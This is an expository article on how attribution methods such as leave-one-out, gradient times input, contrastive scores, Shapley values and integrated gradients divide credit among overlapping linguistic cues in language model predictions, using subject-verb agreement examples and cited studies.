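# How attribution methods divide credit among overlapping linguistic cues

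## What does an attribution score measure, and when do cues overlap?

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. Attribution methods explain one such prediction by giving each input word a number, its attribution score, for how much it contributed to the output. The score is positive if the word raised the output and negative if it lowered it. In an example from *Finding Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet, 2024), the subject "keys" has a positive score for the verb that follows, and "cabinet", which stands between them, has a negative one.

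A list like this is easy to read as long as each word affects the prediction in only one way and independently of the other words. Few sentences meet both conditions. The next word has to fit the grammar and make sense, and a single context word often bears on both. A cue is any context word that carries information about the predicted word. Two cues may carry the same information, contradict each other, or matter only in combination. Attribution methods still return one number per word, so each method has to divide up effects that several cues produce together.

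### From context to logits

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes their computation in a form that suits attribution. The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to the numbers at every position.

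Part of what a layer adds comes from attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions. An attention head computes a weight for every position up to and including the one it is updating, multiplies each position's transformed contents by its weight, and sums the results. A feedforward block then processes each position separately. The effect of one word can depend on the other words, rather than simply adding to theirs, because the attention weights depend on which words are present and the feedforward block applies a nonlinear function.

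After the last layer the model converts the numbers at the final position into one raw score for each word in its vocabulary. This raw score is the logit. A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

P(w) = exp(f_w) / Σ exp(f_v), with the sum running over all words v

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only differences between logits have a fixed meaning. If the logit of "bark" is 2 higher than that of "barks" after "The dogs near the cat ___", then "bark" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable, whatever the other logits are.

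Ferrando and colleagues report that most researchers consider attention weights unfaithful as explanations, even though they resemble attribution scores in giving one number per earlier word. A weight gives the share of a position that gets through, but not the size of the transmitted numbers or what later layers do with them. In *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024) compared several measures on the older models BERT and GPT-2. Raw attention produced a random-looking pattern over the relevant words, while two measures that account for the transmitted values agreed with each other.

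### Two simple scores

The most direct way to score a word is to take it away and run the model again. Write x for the input, xᵢ for the embedding of word i, x₋ᵢ for the input without that word, and f for the output of interest, for instance the logit of "bark". The leave-one-out score is

LOO(i) = f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ)

Suppose removing "dogs" from "The dogs near the cat" lowers the logit of "bark" as the next word from 9 to 5. The score of "dogs" is then 4. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) applied this procedure, called erasure or occlusion, to words in film reviews and measured the change in the log-likelihood of the correct sentiment label. Some words had negative scores. For example, removing "bonehead" from a review praising "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" made the correct label more likely under their model.

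*AttriBoT* (2024) describes leave-one-out as perhaps the simplest and most interpretable notion of importance. It is slow, though, because it requires one run of the model on the full context and another for each item removed. There are also several ways to remove a word. Deleting "dogs" leaves the ungrammatical "The near the cat", and Ferrando and colleagues warn that such unnatural inputs can lead a model to make predictions it would not otherwise make. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, keep the word's slot but fill its embedding with zeros, as does *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024). *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) instead blocks all attention to the word in every layer, so that the remaining words keep their positions. Whatever replaces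 the missing word is called the baseline, and a score is always relative to it.

Gradient times input avoids the repeated runs. The gradient of f with respect to xᵢ, written ∇ᵢf(x), gives the rate at which the output changes as each number in the embedding changes slightly. The score multiplies each rate by the corresponding number in the embedding and adds up the products:

GI(i) = ∇ᵢf(x) · xᵢ

Gradient times input estimates the leave-one-out score with a zero embedding as baseline. If the output followed a straight line as xᵢ shrank to zero, its value at the end would be f(x) − ∇ᵢf(x) · xᵢ. Substituting this for f(x₋ᵢ) in the first formula leaves ∇ᵢf(x) · xᵢ. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) makes this point in more general terms. The estimate is exact for a linear function but can be badly wrong for a curved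 one. The method is attractive because a single backward pass through the network yields the scores of all words at once. It is still in use, and *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that researchers who study the internal components of models rediscovered it and renamed it attribution patching.

### Agreement, attractors and collocation

In English, a present-tense verb matches its subject in number, as in "the kid plays" and "the kids play". This is called subject-verb agreement. The subject is not always the noun nearest the verb, and *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) made this difficulty a standard test of whether a network has learned syntax. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the subject is "keys", but a rule that matches the verb to the most recent noun, "cabinet", would give "is". "Cabinet"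 is an attractor, a noun other than the subject whose number or gender differs from the subject's.

Attractors still affect recent models. Von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, tested eleven transformers of up to 4 billion parameters on sentences such as "The slogan on the posters was/were". They measured surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of a word's probability. Surprisal averaged 5.5 bits for grammatical verbs and 11.3 for ungrammatical ones, so the models distinguish the two. But after a singular subject, a plural attractor lowered the surprisal of the wrong verb by 2.4 bits, making it about five times as probable. A singular attractor after a plural subject had a far smaller effect, roughly a third of a bit.

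Pronouns agree with their antecedents in gender. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes, 2019) uses the example "The monk liked the nun, because she was always nice to him", where "she" refers to the nun and "monk" is the competing noun.

Collocation is the tendency of two words to occur together, whatever their grammatical relation. Dogs bark and cats meow, and text reflects it. Now take the fragment "The dogs near the cat ___" with four candidates for the blank:

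| Candidate | Its number matches | Its meaning goes with |
|---|---|---|
| bark | dogs | dogs |
| barks | cat | dogs |
| meow | dogs | cat |
| meows | cat | cat |

"Dogs" carries plural number and an association with barking. "Cat" competes with it on both number and association, although the figures from von der Malsburg and Padó suggest that its effect on the verb's number, as a singular noun after a plural subject, will be weak. Only "bark" fits both the grammar and the association with the subject. Linzen (2018), in *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?*, points out the problem that a model can find the right noun in such sentences without any syntax. Given "The dogs playing in the neighborhood park", it can rule out the other nouns because neighborhoods and parks do not bark.

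Number and collocation may not be two separate cues for a model that learned both from the same text. "Dogs" occurs with "bark" and "dog" with "barks", so a model that memorised enough such pairs would often get agreement right. Hobbs and McCoy (2026), in *Collocational bootstrapping*, give evidence that collocations can help a model learn number agreement. They trained small transformers on artificial sentences in which all nouns had the same number, so the data did not directly distinguish agreement with the subject from agreement with the nearest noun. The models still learned to make verbs agree with their subjects when each verb had moderately predictable subjects. They did not do so reliably when the pairings were close to random or almost fixed.

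Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, come closest to separating number from co-occurrence. They added pairs of invented nouns to two Qwen3-VL models, which process images as well as text, and kept everything else in the models frozen. They taught the difference between singular and plural through pictures alone, with captions that did not reveal number. The invented nouns had no history of occurring with any verb, yet the models chose the agreeing verb more often than chance, even with three attractors between noun and verb. Accuracy was lower than for real nouns and fell as attractors were added. The result supports treating the number of "dogs" as a separate cue, at least in these models, but it does not measure how much a given prediction of "bark" depends on number and how much on co-occurrence.

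### Four kinds of overlap

The simplest overlap is one word carrying two cues, as "dogs" carries both plural number and an association with barking. Both cues raise the logit of the candidate "bark", so a score of 4 could be 3 from number and 1 from association, or the reverse. For "barks", if the association adds 3 to the logit and the plural subtracts 3, "dogs" scores zero, the same as a word with no influence.

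In other cases, several words carry the same cue. Amirzadeh and colleagues give the example of a short text about Mary where "Mary", "She" and "her" all precede a final "she", and any one of them is enough to determine its gender. They call such cases underexplored because most earlier work looked at a single relevant word. Changing "The" to "These" in the dog sentence would create the same overlap for grammatical number.

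Attractors create conflicts between cues. The plural subject "dogs" favours "bark", while the singular attractor "cat" favours "barks". Grammar and association can also conflict. For example, "meow" agrees with "dogs" in number but is associated with cats.

Cues of the last kind work only together. The next verb must be plural in "The dogs near the cat ___", to match "dogs", but singular in "The dogs that the cat ___", as in "The dogs that the cat chases". "Near" and "that" have no grammatical number, but each helps determine which noun the verb agrees with. Jumelet and colleagues describe a related dependence in time, where the subject determines the verb's form and the words in between determine when that information is needed.

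A small arithmetic example shows how the last three kinds affect a list of scores. Two words can each be present or absent, and the logit is zero when both are absent.

| How the two words set the logit | Both present | First removed | Second removed | Leave-one-out scores | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict: first adds 2, second subtracts 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 and −1 | 1 |
| Same cue: either word is enough for 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
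| Joint cue: 2 only if both are present | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 and 2 | 4 |

In the first row, the scores add up to the two words' joint effect. In the second, both scores are zero, although the words together raise the logit by 2. In the third, the scores add up to twice the joint effect. Shrikumar and colleagues show that gradient times input also gives zero to both inputs when either would suffice, and for a product of two inputs it also gives each one full credit.

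No choice of two scores can solve this problem, because the effect in the second and third rows belongs to the pair of words. A method can credit the effect to both words, to neither, or partly to each, as Shapley values do by averaging each word's contribution over the orders in which words could be added. Each option is a convention for dividing credit. For this reason, Jumelet doubts that a simple sum of importance scores can explain a complex decision.

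### Reading scores as evidence of grammar

The convention matters most to someone inferring from the scores that a model uses grammar. A model that matches a plural verb to a plural subject and a model that has merely stored the pair "dogs" and "bark" will both give "dogs" a high score for "bark". Ferrando and colleagues note that attribution scores are likely to mix grammatical correctness with semantic appropriateness, and Yin and Neubig address this by explaining why the model chose one word instead of another. A ranking that puts the subject first may satisfy a linguist but still be poor evidence of what the network computed, which is the question of faithfulness.

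A correct verb also doesn't show that the model needed syntax. Linzen and colleagues found that a network given only the common nouns of a Wikipedia sentence, in order, predicted the verb's number correctly about 95% of the time. *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences* (2022) reports that BERT, like human participants, relies on a sentence's meaning as well as its structure when handling agreement.

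Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, used attribution scores to conclude that LSTMs, the recurrent networks that transformers have since replaced, match verbs with their subjects. Hao scored how much each word in the test sentences contributed to the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb. Across sentence types, the more often the subject had the largest score, the more often the model chose the right verb (a correlation of 0.65). But the subject had the largest score in only 65% of the simplest sentences, and in 16% of sentences such as "The officers that the parents hate laugh". The word "the", which does not mark number in English, often scored at least as high as the noun beside it. Hao's analysis suggests that "the" scales the contribution of its noun. If so, part of the score for "the" is a joint effect with the noun, even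 though "the" could not have determined the verb's number on its own.

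## Which choice between words is being explained?

When a model continues "The dogs near the cat" with "bark", it picks a verb that is plural, is in the present tense, and names something dogs do. A context word may help with some of these properties but not others. The attribution score for the logit of "bark" combines these contributions, so a high score for "dogs" could reflect the noun's number, its meaning, or just the fact that verbs tend to follow nouns. Yin and Neubig argue that this mixing hurts explanations of language models more than explanations of text classifiers, because a language model picks from tens of thousands of words rather than a few labels.

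Yin and Neubig's example is "Can you stop the dog from ___", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from". This is sensible because "from" must be followed by a verb ending in "-ing", which rules out most of the vocabulary. But "crying" and "walking" fit after "from" just as well. When Yin and Neubig asked why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying", "dog" stood out. When they asked why it predicted "barking" instead of "walking", the word that stood out was "stop", which suits a verb for something unwelcome.

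The predicted word in such a question is the target, and the alternative is the foil. Everyday why-questions have foils too, though people seldom state them. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, recall the bank robber Willie Sutton, who said he robbed banks "because that's where the money is". The questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leaving them alone, but his answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places.

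### Subtracting the foil

Contrastive attribution explains the difference between two logits instead of one logit. Write

D(x) = f_target(x) − f_foil(x)

The difference D is the logarithm of the odds of the target against the foil. Yin and Neubig use it in three existing methods: erasure (also called leave-one-out), gradient times input, and gradient norm. Gradient norm adds up the absolute values of the numbers in a word's gradient, so it measures how sensitive the output is to that word, regardless of direction.

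| Method | Score for one logit f | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | ‖∇ᵢf(x)‖₁ | ‖∇ᵢD(x)‖₁ |
| Gradient times input | ∇ᵢf(x) · xᵢ | ∇ᵢD(x) · xᵢ |
| Erasure | f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ) | D(x) − D(x₋ᵢ) |

A positive contrastive erasure score means that removing the word shifts the odds towards the foil. Gradient times input estimates the same shift. The contrastive gradient norm is never negative, so it can mark "cat" as important to the choice between "bark" and "barks" but can't show which of them "cat" makes more likely.

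Erasure and gradient times input do not need to be run on D. Both methods are linear in the output, so a word's contrastive score is its score for the target minus its score for the foil. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* writes contrastive attribution in general as this subtraction, but for gradient norm, where the order of operations affects the result, it subtracts the gradients before taking the norm, as Yin and Neubig do.

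### One noun and four verbs

Suppose a linear method gives "dogs" the following scores for the four candidates after "The dogs near the cat". The numbers are invented.

| | Plural verb | Singular verb |
|---|---|---|
| Barking | bark: 3.0 | barks: 1.0 |
| Meowing | meow: 0.5 | meows: −1.5 |

The score of 3.0 for "bark" can't be split into number and association by looking at it alone. The foils do the splitting:

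- "Bark" against "barks" gives 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0. The two words differ in number, and both name barking.
- "Bark" against "meow" gives 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5. Both are plural, so what remains is the association of dogs with barking.
- "Bark" against "meows" gives 3.0 − (−1.5) = 4.5. The words differ in both respects, and the score mixes them.

The mixed score is the sum of the other two, 2.0 + 2.5, for two reasons. First, by linearity, the step from "bark" to "barks" plus the step from "barks" to "meows" must equal the step from "bark" to "meows", because the score for "barks" cancels. Second, with these particular numbers, the step from "barks" to "meows" is worth 2.5, the same as the step from "bark" to "meow", so association counts equally whether the verb is singular or plural.

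Now change the score for "meows" from −1.5 to −0.5 and leave the rest alone. "Bark" against "meows" drops to 3.5, although the separate contrasts for number and association are still 2.0 and 2.5. Linearity has not failed. Via "barks", the steps are 2.0 for number and 1.5 for association. Via "meow", they are 2.5 for association and 1.0 for number. Both routes add up to 3.5, but they divide it differently, because number now matters more for a barking verb than for a meowing one. The discrepancy is

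3.0 − 1.0 − 0.5 + (−0.5) = 1.0

This 1.0 is an interaction between number and association. Someone who computed only the contrasts with "barks" and "meow" would expect 4.5 for the mixed contrast and miss the interaction. Scoring all four verbs takes little computation and shows whether the two properties can be treated separately.

This arithmetic does not work for gradient norm. Suppose embeddings had two numbers, and the gradient for "dogs" was (2, −2) in the contrast of "bark" with "barks" and (−1, 3) in the contrast of "barks" with "meows". Each has an L1 norm of 4. The gradient for "bark" against "meows" is their sum, (1, 1), whose norm is 2. The mixed contrast then looks less sensitive to "dogs" than either of its parts, because entries with opposite signs partly cancel before the norm is taken.

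### Do the scores land on the grammatical evidence?

Yin and Neubig tested their contrastive scores on BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair differ minimally, and only one is acceptable, as in "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". Each set, called a paradigm, covers one pattern. Yin and Neubig report using 12 paradigms from five areas of grammar, although their detailed results list 11. For each paradigm, they wrote a rule to pick out the word that determines which alternative is acceptable, such as the antecedent of a pronoun, the subject of a verb, or the determiner before a noun. The acceptable word was the target and the unacceptable one was the foil.

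They then checked how well the scores from GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion), both small and old by now, matched these rules. One measure, the dot product, adds up the scores on the deciding words. Another, probes needed, counts how many other words a reader going down the ranking would meet before a deciding word. The last is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a deciding word always comes first and falls to a half if it always comes second. Its averages were:

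| Method | GPT-2, target only | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, target only | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gradient times input | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Erasure | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Contrast improved the average in 17 of the 18 combinations of method, model and measure. The exception was the dot product for gradient times input on GPT-2, which fell from 0.25 to 0.15. But because BLiMP sentences are short, random scores reach a mean reciprocal rank of 0.58 on GPT-2 and 0.59 on GPT-Neo, so some of the gains are over scores that were little better than random. The dot product is the weakest measure, and Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, dropped it when they repeated the test with other methods because it favours gradient norm, whose scores are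 all positive.

For GPT-2, contrast improved the ranking more when the deciding word was further from the prediction, a pattern that fits the "stop the dog" example but doesn't show in the averages. The correlations across paradigms ranged from 0.62 for erasure to 0.84 for gradient times input. GPT-Neo showed the same pattern for both gradient methods but the opposite for erasure, at −0.51. In Yin and Neubig's detailed results for gradient times input on GPT-2, contrast raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.47 to 0.79 for pronoun gender, where the antecedent was about three words away. It lowered the mean reciprocal rank from 0.98 to 0.51 for pairs such as "Phillip was lifting this mouse" and "this mice". There, "this" comes immediately before the noun, and gradient times input tends to favour the preceding word, so the near-perfect score without a foil may reflect the position of "this"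 more than its grammatical number.

Contrast brought all three methods closer to the grammatical rules on all three measures when GPT-2 preferred the acceptable word, but had no consistent advantage when it preferred the unacceptable one. One would hope for this from a faithful method, because a model that picks "himself" for Katherine has presumably not made proper use of "Katherine". Agreement with a grammatical rule therefore measures plausibility, meaning how well an explanation matches what people expect, rather than faithfulness.

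Yin and Neubig also tested whether the scores help people predict the model's choice. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw a sentence, two candidate words and, in most conditions, an explanation, and guessed which word GPT-2 assigned the higher probability. The experimenters balanced the 4,000 trials so that the model was wrong in half of them. Without an explanation, the students were right 61.4% of the time.

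| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Students found it useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | |
| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 64.9% |

Contrast raised accuracy by about one and a half percentage points, right at the conventional threshold of significance (p = 0.05). It had a much clearer effect on how useful the students found the explanations, mostly because so few of them liked plain erasure. The students did worst at choosing between "son" and "brother", "fast" and "super", and "black" and "green". Errors were most common where no word in the sentence favoured either candidate, and a list of scores is little help in such cases.

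Contrastive explanations offer less advantage when a model has fewer possible outputs. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) compared contrastive and non-contrastive explanations on four text-classification datasets, using RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5. The explanations largely agreed, and both matched the words people had marked as reasons equally well. When a film review can only be positive or negative, "why positive?" already means "why positive instead of negative?", so naming the foil adds little. Naming it adds more to a question like "why bark?", because the alternative could be any other word in the model's vocabulary.

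### The same method, other questions

A foil is one of several settings that determine what a score means. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, lists five: the number being explained (a logit, a probability or a difference), what stays fixed, which part of the output is being explained, how the model generates text, and which words may receive credit. Nguyen calls a full specification an attribution contract and argues that scores have no definite meaning without one.

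Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", and we ask what helped it predict "noir" as the next word. The French words already written are legitimate inputs to that prediction and may deserve most of the credit. We could instead ask which part of the English sentence accounts for "noir", and then the answer should be "black". Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading scores that address the first question as an answer to the second.

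Nguyen measured how much these settings matter on OLMoE-1B-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters that uses roughly one billion for each token. The model answered 120 questions from a public dataset in up to 16 tokens each, and Nguyen scored the input with integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the real input. When every earlier token could receive credit, the model's own answer so far received 29% of the total, the question 25%, the system prompt 10%, and formatting tokens the remaining 36%. Nguyen then held the answer so far fixed and let only the prompt receive credit. The ranking of the prompt's tokens changed considerably. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.63 (1 would mean the same order), and they shared about half of their top five tokens.

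Even the choice between explaining a word's logit and explaining its probability changes how the input tokens are ranked. In Nguyen's experiment, the rankings for the logit and the log-probability of the same token correlated at 0.57. Those for the log-probability and the probability correlated at 0.47, even though a probability and its logarithm always rise and fall together. Nguyen explains that the gradient of the log-probability is the gradient of the word's logit minus an average of the gradients of all logits, weighted by the words' probabilities. An explanation of a log-probability is therefore already contrastive, with the whole vocabulary, weighted by probability, as its foil. Software can make this choice for the user. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) describes a library that explains the log-probability of a text the user supplies, unless the user defines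 another quantity. *Inseq* (2023), a toolkit for the same purpose, offers contrastive comparison as an option.

Naming a single foil removes part of this ambiguity. Since D is the logarithm of the odds, it is the same whether the analyst starts from logits or log-probabilities, but subtracting plain probabilities can give a very different result. Suppose a cue raises the probability of the target from 0.45 to 0.90 and that of the foil from 0.005 to 0.010. Both probabilities double, so the odds between them stay the same and the cue's contrastive score should be zero. Subtracting plain probabilities instead gives a score of 0.45 − 0.005 = 0.445, nearly the same as the score without a foil.

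Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, ran into this problem in models that translate speech. They asked which parts of a recording make a model translate "curious" into Italian as feminine "curiosa" or masculine "curioso". In their English-to-French tests, maps based on a difference of probabilities correlated at 0.93 with maps that used no foil. When they replaced the difference with P(target) / (P(target) + P(foil)), which for single tokens depends only on D, the correlation fell to 0.33. The new maps also did better in a deletion test, where removing the 5% of the recording ranked highest changed more than 70% of feminine translations to masculine, counting only cases where the model still produced one of the two forms.

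### Who chooses the foil?

For number agreement, choosing a foil (the alternative word) looks easy, because one can keep the verb and change its ending. Hackenbuchner, Tezcan and Daems (2025), in *What Triggers my Model?*, did the equivalent for gender. They had a model translate 60 English sentences that leave a person's gender open, then rewrote each German translation by hand with the opposite gender, for instance "Beraterin" (a female adviser) for "Berater" (a male adviser). They compared the model's scores at the first token where the versions differed, often the article "der" or "die", so the preceding text was identical. Since the foil changes only gender, a high attribution score for an English word suggests that it influenced the model's choice of gender. In a sentence about a whisky producer and a consumer, the words that mattered most for the consumer's gender were "scotch" and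 "maker".

Outside grammar, a word seldom has such an obvious alternative to serve as the foil. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) covers systems that look up documents before answering, and uses the model to generate the foil. It removes the documents from the prompt, keeps the answer written so far, and takes the word the model would now predict. Comparing this word with the original then shows which parts of the documents changed the prediction.

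Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the most explicit procedure in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*. They studied failures of Qwen3 models on common benchmarks, so their target is the first token that makes an answer go wrong. To find a foil, they search the model's ten most likely tokens at that point and take the highest-ranked one that would correct the answer. If none would, they search the top ten of a larger model in the same family, and if that also fails, they choose by hand. In one case, Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma after the user had forbidden them. With " and" as the foil, the word "commas" in the instruction did not count against the comma in Qwen3-0.6B, but it clearly did in Qwen3-4B.

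For their main analysis, Tan and colleagues accepted a foil only if substituting it corrected the answer. They found no acceptable foil for 37% to 68% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, which was the main reason most failures dropped out of the study. The remaining errors are ones that changing a single token can correct, and the findings may not apply to other errors.

The exact foil seems to matter more the further it changes the question. Tan and colleagues tried three other foils for each of 12 failures, and on average 7.5 of the ten highest-scoring tokens stayed the same. Yin and Neubig had found something similar on a larger scale. They computed GPT-2's explanations for 10,000 foils per target and grouped the foils whose explanations were alike. For the target "he", one group contained "she", "her", "herself" and "hers". For the plural verb "go", one group contained singular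 verbs such as "causes", "looks" and "needs". Foils that pose the same grammatical choice tend to draw on the same evidence, so an analyst interested in number need not worry much about which singular verb to use. By contrast, *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) points out that the explanation for why a classifier labels someone a dentist can differ depending on whether the alternative is an accountant or a surgeon.

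Leaving the foil unstated is the worst option, because readers will supply their own. Besch and Gerstenberg gave about 200 people short scenarios followed by a why-question, such as "Why did Sally open the window?", and asked one group which alternative the questioner had in mind. Their answers correlated more strongly with what a second group thought could have happened instead (0.82) than with what a third group had expected to happen next (0.58). GPT-5.2 and three older language models were less consistent. The alternatives they named as possible predicted the foils they chose only weakly or not at all. A reader shown a list of scores for "why bark?" will likewise assume some alternative, which may differ from the analyst's.

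### What drops out of a contrast

Evidence that supports target and foil equally gets a score of zero. The method is designed to do this, which is why "from" drops out of the comparison of "barking" with "crying". But a low score is easy to misread. In the contrast of "bark" with "meow", the plural of "dogs" supports both verbs equally, so its low score shows only that number did not help the model choose between two plural verbs, and the model may still have used number. To learn why the model expected a verb at all, the analyst needs a foil that isn't a verb.

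The subtraction also discards the individual values of the scores. "Dogs" gets 2.0 for "bark" against "barks" because it raises "bark" by 3.0 and "barks" by 1.0. It would get the same 2.0 if it left "bark" unchanged and lowered "barks" by 2.0. The two scores before subtraction show whether the plural noun promotes the right verb or suppresses the wrong one.

The choice of foil reflects the analyst's hypothesis. Choosing "barks" assumes that grammatical number is the property to test, so the scores will be about number even if the model's main alternative to "bark" was "sleep". A memorised pair, "dogs bark", could also produce the same 2.0 without any use of number.

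Some choices may have no cue behind them. In the tests by Conti and colleagues, removing the most important parts of the recording flipped only about 30% of masculine translations to feminine. They suspect that the model defaults to masculine unless something in the recording points to feminine. If so, there is no good explanation in the inputs for why the model chose the masculine form.

Even a well-chosen foil does not determine how to share credit between words that carry the same information. Ferrando and colleagues (2023) left out two of the BLiMP paradigms used by Yin and Neubig because so many sentences in them resemble "Many people have hidden away". Contrasting "have" with "has" correctly narrows the question to number, but "many" and "people" are both plural. The model could rely on either word, but the rule for identifying evidence counted only "people".

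## How is credit split between cues that duplicate or need each other?

Attribution methods differ in how they divide the credit for "have" over "has" between two plural words such as "many" and "people". Models small enough to write out in full show these differences.

Each model below takes two cues, a and b. Its output, such as the difference between the logits of "have" and "has", is 0 with neither cue and 4 with both. The cues are redundant if either alone produces the full output, joint if neither has any effect alone, and additive if each contributes a fixed amount regardless of the other.

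| Model | Output with a only | Output with b only | Leave-one-out scores | Scores from keeping one cue alone | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 4 | 4 | 0 and 0 | 4 and 4 | 2 and 2 |
| Joint | 0 | 0 | 4 and 4 | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| Additive | 2 | 2 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |

Leave-one-out again gives redundant cues no credit and counts the effect of joint cues twice. Keeping one cue and removing the other does the reverse. The two scores agree only for the additive model.

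### Averaging over orders

The Shapley value combines both measurements. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members. In attribution, the words are the team, and v(S) is the model's output when only the words in the set S are present. One adds the words one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages each word's changes over all possible orders. For n words this gives

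φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], with the sum running over all sets S that do not contain i

The fraction is the probability that exactly the words in S come before word i in a random order. Two cues can come in only two orders. In the redundant model, a adds 4 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, which averages to 2. In the joint model, it adds 0 when it comes first and 4 when it comes second, which also averages to 2. In the additive model, it adds 2 either way.

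With two cues, the Shapley value is the average of the score for keeping a cue alone and the leave-one-out score. This average does not distinguish the three models, but the difference between the scores does. Subtracting the keep-alone score from the leave-one-out score gives −4 for redundant cues, 4 for joint cues and 0 for additive ones. Interaction scores build on differences of this kind.

Other methods with the same basic properties would do no better. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods whose scores add up to a total, list the four axioms that single out the Shapley value:

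- Efficiency, or completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the full output and the output with nothing present.
- Symmetry: two words that are interchangeable in v get the same score.
- Dummy: a word that never changes v gets zero.
- Linearity: if v is a weighted sum of two other functions, so are the scores.

In all three models, the cues are interchangeable and the total is 4, so any method that satisfies efficiency and symmetry must give each cue a score of 2.

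*MinShap* (2026) raises a similar objection to using Shapley values to choose variables for a statistical model. In its example, X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and only X₃ influences the outcome directly. X₁ adds nothing once X₃ is known, but it still has a positive Shapley value because it is informative when added before the other two. *MinShap* proposes replacing the average over orderings with a summary that targets redundancy.

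The average has an advantage when there are more than two cues. Suppose the output is 4 if a is present with at least one of b and c, and 0 otherwise. Removing only b or only c doesn't change the output, and neither has an effect alone, so both simple scores are zero for b and c. Their Shapley values are 2/3 each, and a's is 8/3. A reader can tell from these values that b and c matter, but not that they can replace each other.

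Computing exact Shapley values requires running the model on every subset of words, which takes 1,024 runs for ten words and over a million for twenty. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond 20 features. For longer inputs, one can estimate the values by randomly sampling the orders in which words are added, or by fitting a weighted regression to a sample of subsets, as the SHAP package does in its KernelSHAP method.

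### Saturation and integrated gradients

Gradients are much cheaper, but they share the weakness of leave-one-out for redundant cues. Let a and b now take any value from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), and write the redundant model as

f(a, b) = 4 · min(a + b, 1)

With both cues present, a + b is 2, well past the point where the output saturates, or stops rising. A slight change to either cue has no effect, so the gradient and gradient times input are both zero.

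*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates saturation with a function of a single input x that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x accounts for the entire output. Leave-one-out would give x credit here, because setting x to zero reduces the output to 0. It fails for two redundant cues because it removes only one at a time.

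The solution Sundararajan and colleagues propose is integrated gradients. The method starts from a baseline x′, moves all inputs towards their real values in a straight line, and adds up the gradients on the way:

IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α is the fraction of the path covered so far. A word's score is the sum of the formula's results for every number in its embedding. In the redundant model with a baseline of zero, both cues equal α along the path. The gradient for each cue is 4 until α reaches 1/2, where the cues add up to 1, and 0 after that. The integral is 4 × 1/2 = 2, so each cue scores 2.

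Integrated gradients are complete, meaning the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), because the small changes along the path add up to the total change. In practice, a computer evaluates the gradient at a limited number of points, and Sundararajan and colleagues report using 20 to 300. Gradient times input amounts to using only one point, the real input, with zero as the baseline.

The result depends on how the model treats cues that are partly present. The function 4 · max(a, b) also describes redundant cues and gives the same outputs whenever each cue is either 0 or 1. But Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) that integrated gradients are undefined for max(a, b) when both inputs go from 0 to 1. The inputs are equal along the whole path, and the function has no gradient where they are equal.

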